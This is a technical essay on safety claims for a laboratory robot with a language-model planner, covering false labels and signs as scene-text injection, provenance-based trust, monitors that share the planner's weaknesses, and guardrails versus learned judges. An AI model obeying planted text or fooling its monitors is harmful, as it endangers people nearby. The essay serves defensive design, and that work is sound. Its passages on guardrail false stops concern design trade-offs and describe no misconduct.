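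The method is overcautious when a proposition appears both with and without negation. For example, `closed(store) ∨ ¬closed(store)` is always true, but the method evaluates it as unknown if the robot can't see the store.

If the link to the alarm panel fails, `alarm` is unknown at every moment. Rule C is still true for a plan that ends at the dock, because the robot gets there whether or not the alarm is sounding. For a plan that ends anywhere else, Rule C is unknown.

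Requiring a positive entry such as `nonflammable(c)` blocks the same plans, but it doesn't distinguish a bottle of acetone from a bottle nobody has examined. If a rule can be true, false or unknown, the robot can discard a plan for which it is false and try to improve one for which it is unknown, by weighing the bottle or asking a person. This doesn't help if the map lists the acetone as definitely water, so the system also needs a way to decide which entries should be marked unknown.

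### Recording where each entry came from

One way to decide what to trust is by provenance, a record of the source of each entry. Liu and colleagues argue that a robot's planner should receive each piece of information with its source, its authority, its age and the actions it may influence. A plausible sentence could then influence different actions depending on whether it was written on a wall or came from an authenticated user, and nobody would have to judge whether it looks malicious.

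For the laboratory map, four sources cover most entries:

| Source | Example | What it may do to the map |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The container has the shape of a solvent can | Add a hazard, but not remove one |
| Geometry | A depth camera finds a bottle on the hot plate | Set positions, such as `on_plate(c)` |
| Scene text | A label reads "water" | Add a hazard, but not remove one |
| Operator | A staff member confirms the contents at the laboratory's terminal | Add or remove a hazard, until someone opens the bottle |

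Suppose the robot reads "water" on the label of bottle 1. Because the source is scene text, `flammable(bottle 1)` stays unknown, and so does the verdict on heating the bottle. If a staff member who has just filled the bottle confirms that it holds water, the entry becomes false and the checker accepts the plan. If the label had read "acetone", the label alone would have been enough to make the entry true.

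The operator's entry needs an expiry condition. The student refilled the water bottle after somebody had correctly recorded it as water, and an entry with no date or condition would have left the old contents on the map.

Recording the source is easy for a text reader but harder for a general vision model. In Iranmanesh and Liu's simulation, CLIP labelled a sticker as the target object because of the words on it. A robot that recorded "source: image classifier" would treat that label as based on appearance and give it too much authority. One remedy is to classify the object again with any text masked. If the label changes, it depended on the text, and the robot should record text as its source.

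Entries can also lose their source when a model combines them. If the robot asks a vision-language model about a bottle and stores the reply "a harmless bottle of water", that reply may be based on the bottle's shape, its label or a guess. The safe convention is to give a combined entry the authority of its least trusted source, which in practice means treating most free-text answers as scene text.

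### Text that can add restrictions but never lift them

The table lets a label add a hazard but not remove one. Its safety follows from the one-sided error result, which requires that perception never miss a proposition that a rule negates and never falsely detect one that the rule doesn't negate.

Let P₀ be the labelling that the robot would have had with no scene text, and P the labelling after it has read the text. The policy has three parts:

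- If a rule contains a proposition only with a "not", text may add it to the labelling but never remove it.
- If a rule contains it only without a "not", text may remove it but never add it.
- If it appears both ways, text may not change it.

Suppose P₀ meets the conditions. If a negated proposition such as `flammable(c)` is true in the room, P₀ contains it, and text can't remove it, so P contains it too. If an unnegated proposition such as `at(dock)` is false in the room, P₀ doesn't contain it, and text can't add it. A proposition that appears both negated and unnegated is the same in P as in P₀. So P also meets the conditions, and any plan that satisfies the rule on P satisfies it in the room.

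This holds for any amount of text, in any wording and at any size, so unlike the certified defences against patches, it doesn't need a limit on the attacker's sticker. But safety then depends entirely on P₀, which must be good enough without reading anything. If P₀ treats every bottle as harmless until a label shows otherwise, it already misses the acetone, and the policy preserves that error. P₀ therefore has to list every container as flammable until a sensor or an operator clears it, so that a label alone is never enough to let the robot heat a bottle.

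The same argument covers checkers such as RoboGuard, which have a language model write the formulas. If text the robot reads can only add formulas, a plan that satisfies the longer list also satisfies the original list. To ensure that text only adds formulas, the checker must also run the model without the text, because in a single run a sign could cause the model to omit a rule.

Letting text add restrictions can still cause harm when a rule demands action. In the kitchen rule `G (contaminated(c) → F discarded(c))`, `contaminated(c)` appears negated once the implication is written out, so this policy would let a false notice make the robot throw away a clean mug. A designer should therefore let text trigger bans on actions, but require confirmation from another source before the robot takes an action that can't be undone.

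The strongest objection is that anyone could immobilise the robot with printed signs. A "closed" sign at each end of the corridor would confine it to whatever room it is in, even during an alarm. Liu and colleagues argue that disabling a robot at a critical time can matter as much as making it do something dangerous.

Someone who can stop a robot by hanging a sign can usually also block the corridor with a chair. But a sign is quicker, and it looks legitimate, so staff may leave it up. Its effect can also outlast its removal if the map stores the closure. To limit the damage, a sign should affect only the place or object it is attached to, so that a notice reading "all robots stop" in one room doesn't halt robots in the next. A closure known only from text should expire unless the robot sees the sign again. Staff should be able to lift the closure from the terminal, and the robot should report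 any sign that blocks an assigned task.

With those limits, the policy suits the hot plate, where a false warning leaves a bottle cold, but it suits evacuation badly. For the route to the dock, the laboratory would do better to rely on wired door contacts and have a person decide in advance whether a paper notice may block the way out.

### When the monitor shares the robot's camera

A monitor adds nothing if it repeats the error it is supposed to catch. If a vision-language model reads "water" on a label and a second call to the same model checks the reading, both answers depend on that label. Similarly, Liu and colleagues point out that a language model judging a plan may share the planner's weaknesses if both use the same model, similar prompts or the same record of the world.

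Asking the same model again sometimes helps. In the fruit-sorting experiment by Samarakoon and colleagues, a second call stopped most of the hostile notes that had worked on GPT-4o. Those notes contained orders, and the second call could compare the plan with the user's command, which the notes had not changed. With a false label, the second call has no such reference to check against.

Estimating the model's uncertainty doesn't solve this either. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) reviews methods such as ensembles, in which engineers train the same network several times and treat disagreement among the copies as a sign of uncertainty. All the copies would agree on a clearly printed "water" label, even if the label were false.

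Rabiee and Biswas instead have the robot check its perception as it drives by comparing the output with other sensors and with views from other positions. The robot marks disagreements as errors, and a second model learns to predict from the raw sensor data when and by how much perception will be wrong, without human annotation. Rabiee and Biswas applied this to estimating depth from two cameras and to building a map while working out the robot's position, and found that the predictions considerably reduced errors in the robot's estimates of its own state. The method depends on redundancy, though. The robot can check depth against a second source, such as another viewpoint, but no view of the bottle contradicts its label, so the second model would never get an example of that error.

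*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which doesn't use object labels. A pretrained image encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers called an embedding. An engineer defines a concept such as "the gripper is holding the object" with reference images, and the proposition is true when the current embedding is within a distance ε of the embedding of any reference image. Temporal operators combine these propositions as in LTL.

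One way to choose ε is to balance misses and false alarms. Another uses recordings in which people have marked when the concept is present. This method finds the largest distance at which the concept was still present in each recording, sorts these distances, and sets ε to one near the top. With 19 recordings and a tolerated error of 10%, ε is the 18th smallest distance. If a new recording comes from the same conditions, the chance of missing the concept anywhere in it is then at most 10%. In a simple navigation task, this method raised the share of true events detected from 83% to 93%, but lowered the share of detections that were correct from 87% to 79%.

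On five recordings of real robot arms, the method scored 0.813 and the vision-language model Qwen2-VL scored 0.390 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. This was a small test against a small model. Kapoor and colleagues note that performance drops when the encoder gives different situations similar embeddings. Water and acetone are an extreme case, since images of the two in identical bottles have identical embeddings. Their main experiments don't include an attacker, and the 10% bound wouldn't apply to one, because a forged scene doesn't come from the same conditions as the recordings. The method could be useful for `on_plate(c)`, which depends on what a scene looks like, but not for `flammable(c)`.

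Before relying on a monitor, an engineer should look for a single act that would make both the map and the monitor wrong. Refilling a bottle, for example, doesn't fool a sensor that checks the seal. But relying on that sensor still means assuming, among other things, that nobody has fitted a new seal, and checking those assumptions would take another monitor. Ruchkin and colleagues list monitoring other monitors' assumptions as future work. The chain of monitors has to end somewhere, usually with something a person controls.

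### Independent guardrails and learned judges

Researchers disagree about whether such checks should be separate modules with explicit rules or a single trained model that judges the scene. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues for separate modules. In its design, one layer monitors perception, planning and control and estimates risk. A second layer can reject a plan or override a motor command, and the planner cannot bypass it. Engineers can verify and update each module independently. Kim and colleagues add that a single learned guardrail has few training examples of the worst accidents, and that judges based on language models can hallucinate or be attacked.

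Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HomeGuard*, argue for a learned judge. Microwaving food is harmless in a ceramic bowl but dangerous in a metal one, and a crowded kitchen contains far more combinations like this than anyone can write rules for. Rule systems also work from textual descriptions of the scene, which Lu and colleagues consider unreliable in cluttered rooms. They don't think an ordinary vision-language model is good enough either, since it may overlook metal cutlery on a plate or treat every microwave as a hazard.

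Lu and colleagues trained their judge to mark the objects involved in the task, then nearby objects that could make it dangerous, and only then give a verdict. The training set contained 10,257 unsafe and 5,710 safe scenes, many of them paired so that only the hazard differed. They report that this training improved risk identification by 30.58% and 41.7% over the two untrained base models and reduced false alarms.

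Their objection to rule systems is sound. It concerns the map and rule premises, which the formal proof does not establish, but the learned judge needs those premises too. An image of acetone in a water bottle is no more informative than a map entry that reads "water". The judge would detect a metal bowl that no rule mentions, while a checker would reliably enforce Rule A on every bottle correctly recorded as flammable. Kim and colleagues don't claim that rules are enough either, and they criticise decision-level checks that assume a complete and correct specification.

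The checker and the judge can be combined in the same way as in the policy for scene text. The judge may block a plan that the checker has accepted, but it can't approve one that the checker has rejected. The checker's guarantee then holds even if someone fools the judge completely, because every plan that reaches the motors has passed the formal check. This arrangement causes more false stops. If three independent modules each wrongly block 5% of safe plans, together they block about 14%. Kim and colleagues suggest deciding jointly how cautious each module should be, so that the caution doesn't simply add up. Otherwise, staff who see one safe task in seven refused may start trying to override the system.

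## How to state the perception assumption in a safety claim

Perception contracts, attacker models and monitors all add conditions to a robot's real-world guarantee. Someone has to write these conditions down, because the laboratory's staff can't maintain conditions they don't know about. Published proofs often leave out the conditions about perception.

### How rarely papers state them

The evidence comes from a 2025 survey by Li and colleagues, which is also the source of the formula that connects a proof to a physical system. They collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on how to control machines such as robots and vehicles, verify them, and check them during operation. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees and tagged each with one or more subjects.

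Of the 637 tags on assumptions, 53.8% concern the mathematical model, such as how it simplifies the system, and 8.5% concern sensing or perception. Perception makes up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than behind performance guarantees, even though a missed obstacle can make a vehicle unsafe. About five of the 496 tags on guarantees (1%) concern security.

Neither figure proves neglect. Li and colleagues left out research on the security of these systems, so the 1% covers only what researchers in other fields wrote about it. They also warn that their broadest tag, abstraction, which makes up 35.5% of the total, may have absorbed assumptions about sensors. If a quarter of it were perception assumptions, the share for sensing and perception would roughly double, from 8.5% to about 17%. Their search terms favoured modelling and verification, and page limits may have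 kept some assumptions out of print. An assumption that nobody forges signs wouldn't count towards the 8.5%, because the survey has a separate tag for faults and tampering, which makes up less than 6%.

In their survey, Li and colleagues advise researchers to state the conditions on sensor data in numbers, such as limits on noise, missing readings and latency (the delay before data arrives), and a minimum recall for the classes of object that matter to safety. Recall is the share of real cases that perception detects. They then recommend looking for weaker conditions under which the guarantee still holds, and showing how the guarantee changes as the numbers are tightened or relaxed. They cite a proof by Yang and Ozay as an example of a precise condition: it holds if at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing.

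A recall limit suits Rules A and B. For `at(dock)` in Rule C, the claim needs a limit on false reports instead.

### What an adequate claim contains

This advice covers ordinary sensor errors. If someone may try to deceive the robot, the claim also has to cover the attacker. An adequate claim then has eight parts:

1. The rule, in formal language and in plain words, with the conditions that must hold when a plan starts.
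2. Every proposition in the rule, and whether the rule can tolerate perception missing it or inventing it.
3. The source of each label, such as a camera, a wired sensor or a member of staff.
4. The environments in which the claim applies.
5. The attacker model.
6. The bound on perception errors, with the tests that support it.
7. The monitor for the assumptions, and what the robot does when one fails.
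8. What is lost if an assumption turns out to be false.

Starting conditions are easy to overlook, but Li and colleagues found that many safety guarantees hold only from certain starting states. In the laboratory, if someone leaves acetone on the hot plate before a plan begins, the robot has broken Rule A at moment 0, and no plan can undo the violation.

Peper and colleagues use "confidence" in two senses when they give error bounds. For the environment in which they collected their data, 95% confidence means that if they repeated the data collection many times, the calculated ranges would contain the true error rate at least 95% of the time. For a new environment, it is a degree of belief, which they calculate by first treating all error rates as equally likely and then updating on data from that environment. Both numbers are useful, but a safety claim should say which kind it reports, because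 readers can't otherwise compare them.

The last part lets staff keep using the robot for some tasks after a fault. If a faulty door sensor affects only Rule B, the robot can still heat bottles at the bench. Without that information, staff have to choose between stopping the robot completely and ignoring the fault.

### Rewriting "every executed plan satisfies Rules A, B and C"

This sentence has two faults. The proof covers plans that the checker accepts, but "executed" also implies that the robot carries them out as planned. "Satisfies" could mean that the rules hold on the map or that they hold in the room.

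The full version depends on the laboratory's equipment. Suppose that the bottle store fits each bottle with an electronic seal, whose circuit breaks when someone opens the cap, and that the doors have wired contacts. The figures here are illustrative. The claim begins with the propositions:

| Proposition | Error the claim has to exclude | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| `flammable(c)` | A miss | True until a staff member enters harmless contents at the terminal and the robot finds the seal intact |
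| `on_plate(c)` | A miss | A scale under the hot plate |
| `at(a)` | A miss | Laser position on a stored floor plan; near a boundary, the robot counts as being in both areas |
| `closed(a)` | A miss | The door contact; an area without a recent reading counts as closed |
| `alarm` | A miss | A wired link to the alarm panel; a dead link counts as an alarm |
| `at(dock)` | An invention | Charging current |

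The rest of the claim reads as follows:

- If the hot plate is empty and the robot is in an open area when a plan starts, Rules A, B and C hold in the room until the plan ends. There is one exception: if someone has opened a bottle and refilled it with a flammable liquid, the robot may fail to notice the broken seal, in at most 1% of such cases.
- The claim covers the laboratory's four areas, at speeds up to one metre per second and in any lighting. The robot heats only single bottles that the store has filled and sealed. The claim does not cover closures that exist only on paper.
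- Anyone may give the robot any instruction, and may print, move or swap any label or sign. Nobody forges a seal or tampers with the robot's software, the wiring, the floor plan or the terminal.
- Engineers opened 299 sealed bottles in the ways they expect in use, and the seal reader detected every one. With 95% confidence, it therefore misses at most 1% of such bottles. The robot's position is accurate to within 10 centimetres, and at most two of any ten consecutive readings from a door contact are missing.
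- The robot reads the seal immediately before it opens a bottle to heat it, and rereads the door contacts while it drives. If the seal is broken, the bottle stays flammable on the map. If the robot loses its position, or the way to the dock is closed during an alarm, it stops and calls a person.

An engineer can then mark which parts the laboratory has proved, which it has measured and which it merely assumes:

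| Part of the claim | Status | What is lost if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The checker accepts only plans that satisfy the rules on the labels it reads | Proved | All three rules |
| Rules that hold on the map hold in the room if the map has none of the excluded errors | Proved | All three rules |
| Each skill changes the room as the checker's model predicts | Measured | Any rule that depends on that skill |
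| The seal reader misses at most 1% of opened bottles | Measured | Rule A, for opened bottles |
| The robot's position is accurate to within 10 centimetres | Measured | Rule B, near the edge of a closed area |
| At most two of any ten door readings are missing | Measured | Rule B, for a door that closes just ahead of the robot |
| The store filled each bottle with what the terminal lists | Assumed | Rule A, for that bottle |
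| Nobody forges a seal | Assumed | Rule A, for that bottle |
| Nobody tampers with the software, wiring, floor plan or terminal | Assumed | Up to all three rules |
| Only the robot uses the hot plate during a plan | Assumed | Rule A |
| Staff do not close an area that the robot is in or about to enter | Assumed | Rule B |
| A route to the dock stays open during an alarm | Assumed | Rule C |

The proofs cover only two of the twelve rows, but no row assumes that labels and signs are true. Under Rule A, the seal and the terminal determine whether the robot may heat a bottle, so a false "water" label doesn't affect that decision.

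The fallback is weak during an alarm, because a robot that stops outside the dock breaks Rule C. The claim must therefore include a person who answers the robot's call, and the laboratory should test how long the person takes to answer.

### Relaxing the numbers

The sensitivity analysis that Li and colleagues recommend can be simple arithmetic. Suppose the robot receives 1,000 bottles a year to heat, and someone has refilled five of them with a flammable liquid since the store sealed them.

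| Share of opened bottles that the seal reader misses | Flammable bottles heated per year, on average |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05, or one in 20 years |
| 5% | 0.25, or one in 4 years |
| 20% | 1 |
| 100% (no seal reader) | 5 |

A manager can use this table to decide whether a better seal reader is worth the money. It also shows that halving the number of refilled bottles has the same effect as halving the reader's miss rate. A rule that staff must throw away empty water bottles may cost less than new equipment.

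The door contacts need a different calculation. If a contact sends ten readings a second and two in a row are missing, 0.3 seconds pass between the readings that arrive. At one metre per second, the robot travels 0.3 metres in that time and needs another 0.25 metres to stop if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The claim therefore covers a door that closes while the robot is more than 0.55 metres away. If five readings in ten may be missing, the distance grows to 0.85 metres. If all ten may be missing, no distance is enough, and the robot relies on the default that treats an area without a recent reading as closed.

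These figures describe accidents, not attacks. Even an attacker who uses only the tested methods and has a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. The robot should report every broken seal to staff so that nobody can keep trying unnoticed.

### Objections to the longer claim

The new claim is much weaker than the sentence it replaces, but that sentence was false, as the refilled bottle showed. The new claim is also useful to a laboratory manager, because most of the added conditions are things people can act on: keeping others away from the hot plate, not closing the store while the robot is inside, and answering the robot's calls.

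The complaint is justified if the claim rarely applies. Suppose only 300 of the 1,000 bottles are still sealed because staff have partly used the rest. The robot must then refuse 700 requests or heat those bottles without a guarantee. A claim should therefore state what share of the robot's tasks it covers. If the share is small, the manager may reasonably decide to have a person do the heating.

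Tests can't validate an attacker model, because no number of them can show that nobody will forge a seal. But a laboratory can test parts of the assumption. For example, it can give a skilled locksmith a box of sealed bottles and a week to open one without breaking the circuit. Success would refute the assumption, while failure would show only that this locksmith couldn't do it in a week. An audit can also establish who has a password for the terminal.

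The rest of the assumption is a judgement about people, and giving it a probability would make it look like a measurement. It is more honest to mark it as assumed, name the person who accepted it, and set a date to review it, because the people who pose a risk can change. For example, a seal that protects ordinary water from a careless student may not be enough once the laboratory has a disgruntled former employee.

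The assumption "perception is accurate" can't be tested as written because it doesn't specify which errors count or how many are acceptable. Li and colleagues require an assumption to be both falsifiable and satisfiable, meaning that some possible situations would violate it and others would meet it. For this reason, they excluded statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably" from their count.

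RoboGuard needs an accurate map, but Ravichandran and colleagues set no limit on the map's errors, and a single wrong entry can hide a person from the checker. A testable version of this assumption might be "every person within five metres of the robot and in view of its camera appears on the map within one second". Someone could test that with a stopwatch by walking up to the robot repeatedly, in different clothes and lighting.

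Testing can also replace an assumption with a measured limit on how often it is false. The laboratory assumes that the store fills each bottle with what the terminal lists. If a chemist analysed 299 randomly chosen bottles and every one matched, the laboratory could state with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of bottles are wrong.

### What standards for automated driving require

Car makers already make claims of this kind in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe. Two standards are particularly relevant to perception. Neither applies to a laboratory robot, but its designers could borrow the methods.

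ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise even though no part has failed, such as when a driving function can't perceive its surroundings correctly. A separate series, ISO 26262, covers faults in electronics and software. Under ISO 21448, developers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn a weakness of the system into a hazard, and set criteria for the risk that remains. The standard has separate clauses for known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Its countermeasures include restricting what the function may do and handing control to a person, which correspond to the laboratory's limit to sealed bottles and its call for help.

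Molloy and McDermid (2022) consider established safety analysis methods poorly suited to machine-learned perception, partly because a classifier can miss objects or report false ones. They propose an adapted method.

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), or UL 4600, covers safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision. UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes it, says a safety case should address questions such as what happens if mud covers a sensor, and should give the timing assumptions and the evidence from tests, simulations or road use. Much of this overlaps with the eight parts. In a statement quoted by The Robot Report, the publisher says that conformance "is not a guarantee of a safe automated vehicle".

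UL 4600 requires an independent assessor. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors, explains that the assessor may work for the developer and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The developer doesn't have to publish any technical details. For a laboratory, not publishing them would be a mistake, at least for the conditions that depend on staff, because people who have never read that they mustn't close the store while the robot is inside will sooner or later do it.

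ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and ISO assigns attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to another standard, ISO/SAE 21434. Effects of the surroundings, such as weather and passive infrastructure, remain within ISO 21448. A forged road sign fits both descriptions because it is part of the surroundings and also an attack, although the attacker never touches the vehicle. The scope statement doesn't settle which standard should cover it.

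UL 4600 requires a security plan but leaves most details of information security to other standards. Its scope does include physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor. A false sign could also count as a physical attack, though the scope doesn't mention one. The related standard UL 4740 covers lidar, the laser scanners that many automated vehicles use. It requires security updates, protection of the vehicle's network and protection against dirt. These measures help when someone interferes with the sensor, but not when a working sensor detects a false sign.

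The US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) treats manipulation of a vehicle's perception as a security matter. Its *Autonomous Vehicle Vision* project is building a public dataset and a testbed with adversarial road conditions, and is still drafting its guidelines. Such tests can improve the error bound in a safety claim, but they can't show who will attack or what an attacker will be able to access.

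A forged sign can end up with nobody responsible for it. The safety engineers may leave it out because it is an attack, and the security engineers may leave it out because nobody has broken into anything. The laboratory can avoid this by keeping accidents and attacks in the same table. Each row marked "assumed" should name the person who has to keep that assumption true.
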